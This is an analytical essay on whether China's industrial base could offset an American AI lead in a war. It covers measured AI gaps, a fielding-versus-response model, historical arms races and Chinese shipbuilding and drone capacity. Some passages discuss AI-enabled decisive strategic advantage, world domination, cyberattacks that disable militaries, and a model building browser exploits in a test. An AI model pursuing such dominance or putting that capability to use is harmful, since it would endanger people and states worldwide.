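# Can a rival's manufacturing capacity offset a lead in AI?

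## What would it mean for factories to offset a lead in AI?

Artificial intelligence can help a state design weapons, write the software that runs them and plan how to use them, so a state with a large lead in AI might get better weapons first. But it still has to build them, usually in large numbers. At the end of 2026, the United States has the strongest AI models, but China is a much larger manufacturer. Writers on AI and national security disagree about whether China's factories could offset America's lead.

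Four terms recur in the dispute. A design lead is how much sooner one state can design better weapons or military software than its rival, here because its AI is better. With a design lead of six months, a state can design today what its rival will be able to design in half a year. The industrial base is the factories, shipyards, machines, skilled workers and suppliers that a state can use to make weapons. Mass means large numbers of weapons, as opposed to a few that are individually superior. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. That is a very high bar, and it is easy to slip into using the term for something much smaller, such as winning a war over Taiwan.

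### The argument that the lead decides everything

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for the military value of a lead in AI. He argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would in effect have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones and working day and night. If they worked on weapons, he says, they would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a twentieth-century army that started with horses and trenches would have tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

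Aschenbrenner next argues that a lead in AI would become a lead in weapons. If research runs ten times faster, a year brings a decade of progress at the old rate, so a rival one to three years behind would go to war with equipment decades out of date. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI starts improving AI very quickly, because systems could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time. The first superhuman systems might decide the conflict before anyone had put them to wide use, for instance by hacking that shuts down the other side's armed forces. He expects the advantage to overcome nuclear weapons too, because better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop whatever the rival still launched.

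Nearly all of this argument is about research, but it also depends on production. By Aschenbrenner's own numbers, disarming a nuclear power this way would take millions or billions of mouse-sized drones and perhaps thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, and only a huge industrial base could make them. He answers that AI would supply that base too, through robot factories that multiply rapidly. So a reader could accept everything he writes about the speed of research, and worry a good deal about the hacking, and still doubt that the drones and interceptors would be built in time.

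He discusses China's industry mainly as a way for China to get superintelligence in the first place. The largest AI training site he foresees would need about 100 gigawatts of power, and in the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks this industrial capacity, together with stolen algorithms, gives China a clear path to competing. If he's right, an industrial base could shorten the design lead before anyone has designed a weapon.

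### A concession about building

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of Aschenbrenner's premise. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and they compare its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they distinguish two sizes of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its rivals in most things but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" is free of that threat and has its rivals at its mercy. A strategic monopoly is roughly the same as Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

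In a passage on military strength, they imagine a superintelligence giving its owner the blueprint for a missile defence that could stop a nuclear counterattack. They concede that how fast the owner can build it may still depend on the industrial capacity it already had.

That claim is a single sentence, qualified by "may", with no estimate of the delay. The historical example beside it is also slightly off the point. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, and Germany overtook it in the Second by adopting tanks more systematically. This shows the importance of fitting a new machine into an army, but it is little evidence of which country had more tank factories. Missile defence is still a well-chosen case, because it is the sort of weapon that would turn subnuclear dominance into a strategic monopoly, and every interceptor has to be manufactured.

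Other possible weapons on their list need much less manufacturing. A cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure would run on computers the leader already owns, as would AI-made deceptions that hide the leader's intentions from enemy commanders. Next-generation drones would need production lines, but sensors that expose submarines fall somewhere in between, depending on how many it takes to cover an ocean. A rival's industrial base can help it counter the drones and the interceptors, but it can only help repair the damage from a cyberweapon.

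Theft of AI models could make factories matter more. If a Chinese copy of an American model can design whatever the original can, the American design lead shrinks to the time the theft took, and the remaining difference between the two sides is mostly in production. Aschenbrenner thinks China could easily infiltrate American labs and wants the United States to secure them immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security good enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, and that the superpowers would do better to compete over chip production and drone manufacturing.

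Sabotage can also cancel a lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that fears a rival's strategic monopoly to sabotage the rival's AI project by hacking it or, at the extreme, attacking its datacentres. Such sabotage requires spies and missiles but hardly any extra manufacturing.

### Matching, denying and winning

"China's factories could offset America's AI" can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about it may have different meanings in mind. To distinguish these meanings, suppose American AI designs an underwater drone that can find and sink ships crossing the Taiwan Strait.

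- China might match the weapon: copy the drone, or design its own, and build enough of them. The evidence that bears on this is how quickly designs leak or rivals reinvent them, whether the drone needs some part that China can't make, and how fast Chinese plants could switch to producing it.
- China might deny the United States a quick victory. For this it doesn't need a drone as good as the American one. Decoys or jammers might do, or simply more ships than the drones can sink, as long as the war continues past the point at which Washington hoped to have won it. Here one would look at how fast armies have found answers to new weapons in recent wars, how large each side's stocks are, and whether the leader could knock out the factories first.
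- China might win outright, taking the island and holding it while American forces run short of drones. This asks the most of the evidence. The war has to last long enough for new production to affect the result, China has to keep its supplies of parts and materials, and the United States has to fail to use the same months to enlarge its own industrial base or pull further ahead in design.

A country can deny its rival a quick victory without matching the rival's weapon, if jammers are cheap and work. It can also match the weapon too late, after its fleet has been sunk, and lose anyway. But winning always requires denial, because a quick American victory would end the war before Chinese production mattered.

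Denial is enough to undermine Aschenbrenner's argument. If the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, no rival can hold out against it. So if China could drag out the war with jammers and cheap boats, the leader would not have that advantage, whoever held Taiwan at the end. A sceptic therefore doesn't have to show that China would win, or even that its weapons would ever be as good as the leader's.

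But holding out in one strait would do China little good if the leader could also find and destroy its nuclear forces. Ships and jammers would be no use if hackers had already shut down the ports, so the size of the lead in hacking matters a great deal.

### How large the AI gap is now

Nobody publishes a direct measure of the AI gap between China and the United States. The usual substitute is to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of how far China is behind.

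Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points on an index built for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor now scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had announced the model on 24 October and, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, already offered it through its own apps that day. The lag was about 53 days if counted from then.

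The gap on that index is two or three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind than the Chinese one, at 177 days, so the method partly measures what companies choose to release openly.

In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind that estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between an American model from March (157) and one from April (162). The best American models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly earlier Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on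 Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A follower six months behind in hacking can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

The measured lead in AI can vary by months depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure is probably the better guide to ability on new problems, such as designing a weapon.

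All these figures compare public models, and the true gap could be larger because, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. There is also evidence that at least one American lab is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes other labs' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted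 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

If a follower starts three months behind and keeps its old pace while such a speed-up doubles the leader's, it would be seven and a half months behind a year later. If the leader sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead, the follower would be about five and a half months behind. But followers can also use AI in their research and learn from what the leader releases. Raschka's figures for public models show no widening so far. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

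Chinese labs also withhold some capabilities from the models they release. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, so the public version of a Chinese model may understate what its maker can do.

Computing power, however, favours the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how good its AI is and how many chips it can run that AI on. Even if China had an equally good model, it could run far fewer copies to work on weapons, so its lag in weapons design would be longer than its lag in models. Nobody seems to have measured how much longer.

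A gap of two to ten months is somewhat short by Aschenbrenner's standards. He thinks a mismatch like the Gulf War's would take a gap of a year or more, and that months would be enough only if AI were improving itself very fast. A doubling of pace at one lab is a step towards that, but well short of the intelligence explosion he describes.

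## How is a head start measured against a rival's response?

A lead of two to ten months in AI could be worth a great deal in a war or nothing at all, depending on how long the leader takes to turn a design into weapons and how long the rival takes to respond. Both times are measured from the day the leader finishes a design, to see whether the leader has enough of the new weapon to affect a war before the rival has enough copies or countermeasures to cancel it. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the effect of an enemy weapon, such as a jammer, a software change or a new tactic.

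The leader's wait is its fielding time, F, and the rival's is its response time, R. Both run in months from the same day:

- F = testing time + (weapons needed ÷ weapons made per month)
- R = time until the rival learns of the weapon + time to design a copy or counter + (counters needed ÷ counters made per month)

The difference, W = R − F, is the window of advantage. If W is zero or negative, the rival is ready at least as soon as the leader, so the leader never has a usable edge. A positive W is decisive only if it is longer than the time the leader needs to win, which could be weeks or years depending on the war.

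### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader needs three months to test a new attack drone and wants 100,000 of them, which its factories make at 10,000 a month. The leader will have them all after 3 + 10 = 13 months, which is F. The rival learns of the drone at month 4, soon after production starts. It takes four months to design a jammer and two more to make the 50,000 it needs at 25,000 a month, so R is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 months. W is R − F = −3 months, so the leader has no window, because the rival has all its jammers three months before the leader has all its drones.

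Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Change to the example | F | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 | −3 |
| The drone stays secret until month 13 | 13 | 19 | 6 |
| The leader makes 50,000 drones a month | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The rival makes only 10,000 jammers a month | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| The rival needs 500,000 interceptors instead of 50,000 jammers | 13 | 28 | 15 |

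If the rival's factories were no faster than the leader's, W would be zero, so the rival's extra output saves it three months here. Still more factories would add little, because even with unlimited output the rival needs eight months to find out about the drone and design a jammer. If the leader could field its drones in less than eight months, no industrial base could close the window.

The rival also needs only two months because its counter is easy to make and one is enough for every two drones. If it needed five interceptors to shoot down each drone, the same factories would take 20 months. A large manufacturer therefore gains most from its factories when it can find a counter that is easy to make, which is partly a design problem.

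AI helps most directly with design. Better AI lets the leader's head start begin sooner, and the rival's own AI shortens its design time. But neither side's testing or production speeds up automatically. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, illustrate how far research could outpace production. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's life.

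Testing alone can take far longer than the three months in the example. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes THAAD, an American missile defence system. The Pentagon signed the contract in 1992, testing began in 1995, and the first system reached the field in 2008. The manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushing development had contributed to the years of failed tests, so bureaucracy wasn't the only cause of the delay. An unmanned Navy helicopter, the MQ-8C, first flew a year after its contract and then spent six years in development and assessment before the Navy cleared it for operations.

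Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It can do this because the drones are cheap and soldiers stop using the ones that fail. A missile defence that has to stop a nuclear attack can't be tested that way.

### Secrecy in place of factories

In the example, keeping the drone secret for another nine months lengthens the window by nine months. To gain as much from faster production alone, the leader would have to build all 100,000 drones in one month, ten times its monthly output. So a state with few factories could, in principle, compensate by hiding what it is building.

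Hiding 100,000 drones would be hard. Thousands of workers and many suppliers would know something about them, and outsiders might see the test flights. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to hide. A drone that requires its own production lines would be hard to hide for much the same reason. Secrecy is more feasible for weapons needed only in small numbers, or during the design stage, when all the work might take place inside one datacentre.

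Even a perfectly kept secret protects the leader only until the rival has the same idea. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that anyone clever enough could discover. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, now the basis of secure communication online, and kept it private for years, but outsiders worked it out themselves and published it. A sufficiently good AI might rediscover technological secrets far more often, without any spying.

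This puts a limit on the second row of the table. If the rival's AI is six months behind, the rival might be able to design the same drone by month 6 without having heard of the leader's. At 25,000 a month, it would have 100,000 copies by month 10, three months before the leader had finished its own. Secrecy would still help, because the rival might not think to ask its AI for such a weapon, but it would help less against a rival with good AI than it did against rivals in the past.

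Secrecy is also risky for the leader. Pruet and colleagues note that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it will have time to respond to an AI-based disruption. A rival that suspects a hidden weapon can't estimate R and may assume the worst. The rival's beliefs about the window can therefore matter as much as the window's actual length.

### Software as the exception

Software needs almost no production, because copying it to a thousand machines costs little more than copying it to one. The production terms therefore drop out of both F and R, leaving testing in F and discovery and design in R. A larger industrial base doesn't help with any of these, but better AI helps with most of them. If a lead in AI is decisive anywhere, it is probably in software, where the four to seven months by which Chinese models trail in hacking would translate fairly directly into a head start.

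Most military software, though, exists to direct hardware. Maven, for example, is the Pentagon's system for finding and selecting targets. An official cited by Steckler says that an older kind of AI raised its capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck about 13,000 targets, or roughly 340 a day. The software could evidently process targets much faster than the military was hitting them. The limit may have been aircraft, bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

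Software upgrades are also worth more to whoever has more machines to install them on. If an American upgrade makes each drone twice as effective, and China gets an equivalent one six months later for a fleet five times the size, the United States has an advantage from its lead during those six months, but China gains more in the end.

Armed forces also don't always install software as soon as they have it. According to Steckler, the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in 2024 put off an AI-based update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. The delay was reasonable for someone under missile fire, but it still added to F.

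### What the formulas leave out

Neither formula includes training. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine. The aircraft already existed and their design was decades old, so F should have been close to zero under the formula. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Steckler reports that Ukraine took several more months, and had some crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

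The rival also has to decide to respond, and this can take longer than the response. LUCAS, an American attack drone, is a copy of Iran's Shahed. A firm with perhaps fifteen employees won the contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But Russia had been launching Shaheds at Ukraine since 2022. Everyone knew about the weapon, and it was simple enough for a tiny company to copy, and the United States still took about three years to get round to it. (The rival in the example gets a free pass on testing, too. Give it the same three months as the leader and R rises to 13, which brings W up to zero.)

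A more serious simplification is that F marks only the day when the leader has everything it wanted. In the original example, production starts at month 3 and the first jammer appears after month 8, so the leader has 50,000 drones before the rival has any defence against them. If 50,000 is enough to sink an invasion fleet, the leader has a chance to strike even though W is −3. But using the drones early reveals them, so the leader has to choose between striking with what it has and waiting for a larger surprise.

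The formulas also cover only one round, while real contests continue. Suppose the leader answers the jammers with a software fix that takes a month, and the rival then needs six months for a new jammer, four to design it and two to build it. The leader regains its edge at month 11, loses it at month 17, and regains it at month 18. If this continues, the leader is ahead for six months out of every seven, which is much better than you would expect from the −3. But if the fix is a new radio that the leader has to build and fit to 100,000 drones, at the old rate of 10,000 a month, it takes ten months, and the rival has its next jammer ready before the leader has finished. Which case is more realistic depends on how quickly armies adapt, and there are some measurements of this from the war in Ukraine.

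Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if military ability jumped very suddenly, because with gradual gains other states could run their own projects and keep rough parity. In terms of the formulas, small improvements may produce a series of windows that are each too short to win in. A leader would need either one very long window or a way to do permanent damage during a short one.

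### HMS Dreadnought and the German reply

Britain's HMS Dreadnought was the first battleship with a main battery of only heavy guns, and the first large warship driven by steam turbines. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own. The design committee reported in March 1905 and the ship entered service in December 1906, so F for a single ship was 21 months. Germany's first equivalent, SMS Nassau, entered service on 1 October 1909, so R was about 55 months. On this count, Britain had a window of 34 months.

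Germany lost very little time learning about the British ship or thinking of an answer. Its designers had been working towards a larger battleship since 1903, and Kaiser Wilhelm II approved an all-big-gun design on 18 March 1905, more than six months before Britain laid Dreadnought's keel. The designers settled the final version in April 1906. Work on Nassau's hull began fifteen months later, and building the ship took another 26 months. Germany had to find the money, widen a canal and enlarge docks for ships of that size. Its firms weren't ready to make turbines in large numbers until 1910, so Nassau used an older type of engine and was about a knot slower than Dreadnought. Britain had screened the slipway at Portsmouth and tried to pass Dreadnought off as an ordinary battleship, but this can't have gained it much time against a rival already working on the same idea.

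Britain did not fight Germany during the 34-month window, so nobody found out whether it would have been long enough. For part of that time Britain had only one dreadnought, because it had held back further orders until after the trials. Production settled the longer contest. Germany passed a law in 1906 for three large ships a year and another in 1908 for four. In 1909, amid a public panic that Germany was secretly building even faster, Britain began a huge programme. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to 26 German ones at the outbreak of war, including ships under construction. It judges that the race was decided almost as soon as it started.

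Britain won the naval race even though Germany was by then making about twice as much steel. Britain had the advantage in shipyards and public finance. According to 1914-1918-online, the British government raised new taxes to pay for its fleet, while the German government found it increasingly hard to do the same. China's total manufacturing output could be similarly misleading if little of its capacity can make the weapon in question.

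Copying a modern weapon may also take much longer than copying a battleship did. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare Germany's success in copying the battleship with China's struggle to imitate American stealth fighters. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex that imitation now saves little time or money, despite globalisation and computer espionage. That seems right for stealth fighters, at least as of 2018, but LUCAS shows that simple drones are easier to copy. Their argument is also about matching a weapon's performance, and a rival that only wants to jam a complicated machine doesn't have to be able to build one.

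### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped another of the same design on Nagasaki 24 days later. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the American test. If both are measured from the American test, F was under a month and the window was about four years.

American secrecy about the atomic bomb failed almost completely. The Soviet project began in 1942, three years before the first American test. Spies passed on details of the American work, and the first Soviet bomb was roughly a copy of the one used on Nagasaki. Theft saved the Soviet Union much of the design work, but it still needed four years after the American test to produce a bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build the reactors and plants that turn it into plutonium. A stolen design is of limited use to a state that can't yet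 make the material, and this would also hold for an AI-designed weapon that needed an ingredient equally hard to obtain.

The American advantage outlasted the first successful Soviet test. In 1950 the United States had 299 warheads and the Soviet Union had five. Five years later the figures were 2,422 and 200. If R means the time until the Soviet Union had enough bombs to deter an American attack, it was well over 49 months, but the exact length depends on how many bombs deterrence required.

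Yet this long window never gave the United States anything close to world domination, partly because few Americans wanted another war in 1945 and partly because bombs were scarce. At the end of 1945 the United States had two, which was not enough to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, whose army occupied half of Europe. Two bombs had been enough against Japan, which was already close to defeat, and F was less than a month. For a war against the Soviet Union, F would have included the years it took to build hundreds more bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and those years used up much of the window. The United States was in this position even though it led in manufacturing as well as design, and it would not have the manufacturing lead over China.

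## How large is China's manufacturing lead, and how much of it could make weapons?

In 2020 China accounted for 35% of global manufacturing output and the United States for 12%, according to figures that Tobin (2025) gave to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Japan had 6% and Germany 4%. These are shares of gross output, which counts the full price of everything each factory sells. A motor sold to a drone maker is therefore counted twice, once when the motor is sold and again in the price of the drone. Value added subtracts what each factory bought from others, and on that measure China's lead over the United States is closer to two to one than three to one.

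China's lead is larger in some of the industries closest to weapons. Funaiole (2026), in *Charting a New Course*, puts its share of the world's steel at over 53% in 2025. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, report that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than every other country combined. They cite an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much there as in the United States, and describe China's supply chains for motors, sensors and batteries as world-leading. Small drones consist largely of these parts, and Shugart (2026), a retired American submarine officer, notes in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military* that China is by far the largest drone manufacturer. Tobin adds that China was the leading producer of electronics by 2020. China also has the electricity to run these industries,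 having added in a decade the generating capacity that worried Aschenbrenner.

The robot total partly reflects China's size. Its factories have 166 robots for every 10,000 workers, while South Korea's have 1,220. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also warn that government subsidies for buying robots give Chinese firms an incentive to exaggerate their purchases.

### Merchant ships and the figure of 232

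The gap is widest in shipbuilding. Xinhua's *前9个月我国造船三大指标全面增长* (2026) reports industry ministry figures showing that Chinese yards finished 58 million deadweight tons of ships (a measure of how much weight they can carry) in the first nine months of 2026, or 63.6% of the world total, and took 81.8% of new orders. That tonnage already exceeded their output for all of 2025, which EconoTimes' *China’s Shipbuilding Lead Could Provide Capacity for Naval Growth* (2026) gives as 53.7 million tons, or 56.1% of the world total. EconoTimes also reports figures from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in which China's share of deliveries rose from 5% in 1999 to 36% in 2015 and 53% in 2024. The American share was 0.11% in 2024, and Funaiole puts it at effectively nothing in 2025.

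The best-known comparison of Chinese and American shipyards comes from a single briefing slide that circulated online. In 2023 the US Navy confirmed that its Office of Naval Intelligence had made the slide. It put Chinese capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and American capacity at less than 100,000, a ratio of at least 232 to one, which people often round to 230.

The division is correct, but the result is a poor guide to a naval war. Gross tonnage measures the volume inside a ship. A bulk carrier is mostly empty hold, while a destroyer has radars, missiles and miles of wiring packed into a much smaller hull, so each ton takes far more work to build. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023) reports the Navy's statement that it compiled the slide from public sources and did not intend it as a deep study of China's commercial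 yards. Trevithick adds that it isn't clear whether, or how far, the American figure included commercial yards.

The American figure is also so small that the ratio hardly means anything. American merchant output in 2025 was zero, so the same calculation for that year would give China an infinite advantage, even though American yards were building destroyers and submarines throughout the year. The slide shows that the United States has almost no merchant shipbuilding to convert, but not that China can build 232 warships for every American one.

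### The warships and missiles China already builds

China's lead in warships is much smaller, though still large. Andrew Erickson of the U.S. Naval War College put China's battle fleet at more than 400 ships in March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office counted 291 ships in the American fleet in May, according to EconoTimes. China's fleet is also newer. *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, from CSIS, the Washington think tank where Funaiole works, reports that about 70% of Chinese warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25% of American ones.

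Applying those shares to the two fleets gives roughly 280 Chinese ships launched since 2010 and 73 American ones, or nearly four to one. This estimate is rough because the shares and the fleet counts come from different years and may not cover the same kinds of ship. It also counts a small corvette and an aircraft carrier as one ship each, and the United States has 11 carriers to China's three, so the ratio would be lower by tonnage. Still, a ratio of about three or four to one is more useful for assessing a war than 232 to one.

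The gap in new construction may also be widening in submarines, where the United States has long been strongest. Bloomberg Government's *China Boosts Output of Advanced Nuclear-Armed Subs, US Navy Says* (2026) quotes the US Navy's intelligence chief, Rear Admiral Mike Brookes, as saying that China has "dramatically increased" submarine production. Two new Chinese classes should enter service from the late 2020s.

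Shugart reports that China has been building more than 800 offensive missiles a year. The Pentagon counts 1,300 medium-range and 550 intermediate-range ballistic missiles that China has deployed, and the Defense Intelligence Agency counts about 600 deployed hypersonic weapons. The United States is only starting to field hypersonic weapons. American production is hard to compare with China's 800 a year because the Pentagon buys and reports its missiles by type, and many of them are defensive or short-range.

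China is the world's largest manufacturer and makes millions of cars a year, but it makes only 800 long-range missiles. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran, and at that pace, with one missile per target, a year of Chinese output would last about two and a half days. China may not have tried to make more, but a country's weapons output doesn't necessarily rise with its output of everything else.

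Civilian factories could help raise weapons output, but retooling a plant takes time, which the formula for the rival's response time left out. In the invented example of the drones and jammers, three months of retooling would use up the rival's entire margin, just as three months of testing would.

### What a merchant shipyard can do for a navy

The Commission estimates that yards with strong military ties account for about 40% of China's annual ship production, according to EconoTimes. Funaiole and his colleagues found the same share in a study of 307 yards. Their 40% is the output of yards belonging to the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), the state-owned conglomerate that builds most of the navy's ships, and not all of those yards are known to build warships. The table covers merchant ships finished from 2019 to 2024.

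| Owner and role | Yards | Share of China's output | Portion for foreign buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC, known to build warships | 12 | 17% | 75% |
| CSSC, not known to build warships | 23 | 23% | 76% |
| Other state-owned firms | 46 | 24% | 58% |
| Private or foreign owners | 226 | 36% | 71% |

Only 17% of the merchant output therefore comes from yards known to have experience with warships. That is still about 4.7 million gross tons a year, roughly 47 times the capacity listed for the whole United States on the Navy's slide.

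The merchant and naval sides of these yards share steel, dry docks and other infrastructure, and welders and crane operators can presumably move between them. The chief engineer of CSSC's Jiangnan yard has publicly urged the industry to apply its civilian shipbuilding methods to military work. But Funaiole concedes that warships and merchant ships differ substantially in design and construction, and that mixing them may make individual yards less efficient. Specialist firms make the radars, sonars and missile launchers, so building more hulls doesn't increase their supply. If those firms could equip only three frigates a year, a yard that could launch ten would have to leave most of them without this equipment.

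Engines were a bottleneck of this sort for China. The arms-transfer database that Funaiole cites lists 144 French-designed diesels for 72 small frigates and 66 probably German ones for 33 destroyers, all built in China under licence. Funaiole instead says that French and German companies directly sold hundreds of marine engines for these kinds of ships. The difference matters in a war because a blockade can stop a shipment of engines but can't so easily stop a Chinese factory that already has the drawings and tools, unless the factory still imports some of the parts.

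Civilian shipyards could probably switch to repairing warships more easily than to building them. A damaged warship already has its radar and engines, and may mostly need a dry dock and people who can cut and weld steel. According to the Navy's slide, China has more than 50 dry docks that could hold an aircraft carrier. American repair yards struggle even in peacetime. Trevithick reports that in November 2022, 18 of the Navy's 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it. If both fleets took heavy damage in the first weeks of a war, this difference might affect how many ships each side had at sea long before either launched a new one.

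Chinese shipyards have little idle space. Asia News Network's *China retains spot as largest shipbuilder* (2026) quotes an industry official as saying that they began the year with three to four years of orders, and that their order book had grown by another 45% by the end of September. To build more warships quickly, China would have to displace merchant ships. A war might free up that space, because about three quarters of CSSC's merchant output goes to foreign buyers, many of them in countries friendly to the United States, such as Denmark, Greece and Japan. Even Taiwanese companies order ships from these yards. If the buyers cancelled or China seized the docks, it would have room for warships, but it would first have to move many half-built container ships.

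### Drone plants and car factories

A factory that makes hobbyist camera drones is close to making weapons. Its motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers can go into a small attack drone, and its workers know how to assemble them. Shugart reports that Ukraine, which has far less industry than China, built more than 4 million drones in 2025 and planned 7 million for 2026. At the planned rate, Ukraine would build the 100,000 drones in the invented example in about five days.

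But most of Ukraine's drones are small and fly short distances. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a converted hobby drone can't cross it with a warhead. Troops who had landed could still use such drones, and ships could launch them. To strike across the strait, China would need something more like Iran's Shahed, which has a simple airframe and a propeller engine. A drone like that is harder to make than a camera drone, but LUCAS showed that a very small firm can design one. China would still have to make the engines and airframes in quantity, which seems better suited to its car industry.

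Either kind of drone also needs an explosive warhead, which neither a drone plant nor a car factory can make. Explosives come from chemical works with their own safety rules and suppliers. A military drone may also need a radio that resists jamming and electronics that are hard to hack, which a hobbyist's drone doesn't need. China has a large chemical industry and a larger electronics industry, so it could make both the explosives and the electronics, but each needs a separate production line, and their output would have to grow as fast as that of the drones.

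Car factories have metal presses, welding lines, paint shops and engineers who know how to make thousands of identical things cheaply. They could presumably make military trucks soon, and drone airframes after some retooling. But more car factories would not relieve a shortage of jet engines, because turbine blades have to survive extreme heat while spinning at great speed, and car plants lack the alloys, furnaces and experienced people needed to make them.

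China's most advanced car plants may not be the easiest to convert to weapons production. Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe one in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles help produce a car every 60 seconds, but they note that industrial robots usually perform a very narrow range of tasks. A welder can learn to weld something else in an afternoon, while a line of robots set up for one car body needs new programs, grippers and fixtures. AI could shorten the programming, and China's own models would help with that even if they are some months behind.

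China also imports much of its automation. It makes 57% of its industrial robots at home, up from about a quarter a decade ago, but only 31% of those in its car industry. Most of the foreign competition comes from Japan and Europe. An embargo would probably take effect slowly, because installed robots would keep working until they needed parts that nobody in China could make. Kuka, one of the big German makers, has also had a Chinese owner since 2016.

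### Preparing before a war

China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the boundary between the civilian economy and the arms industry, so that each can use the other's technology and plants. Tobin quotes Article 34 of China's National Defense Law, revised in 2020, which lists "peacetime-wartime integration" and "priority to military products" among its principles. The state can therefore do some of the work of converting civilian plants to arms production years before it needs the arms.

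The policy is easy to observe at sea, where China has taken steps that don't require factories to convert after a war starts. CSSC has spent billions of dollars moving several of its biggest yards to sites such as Changxing Island in Shanghai, partly so that naval and merchant work can share facilities. China has also modified civilian car ferries so that amphibious armoured vehicles can drive straight out of them into the water, and the army has practised this. Shugart also describes special floating bridges built so that such ferries can unload onto a beach without a port.

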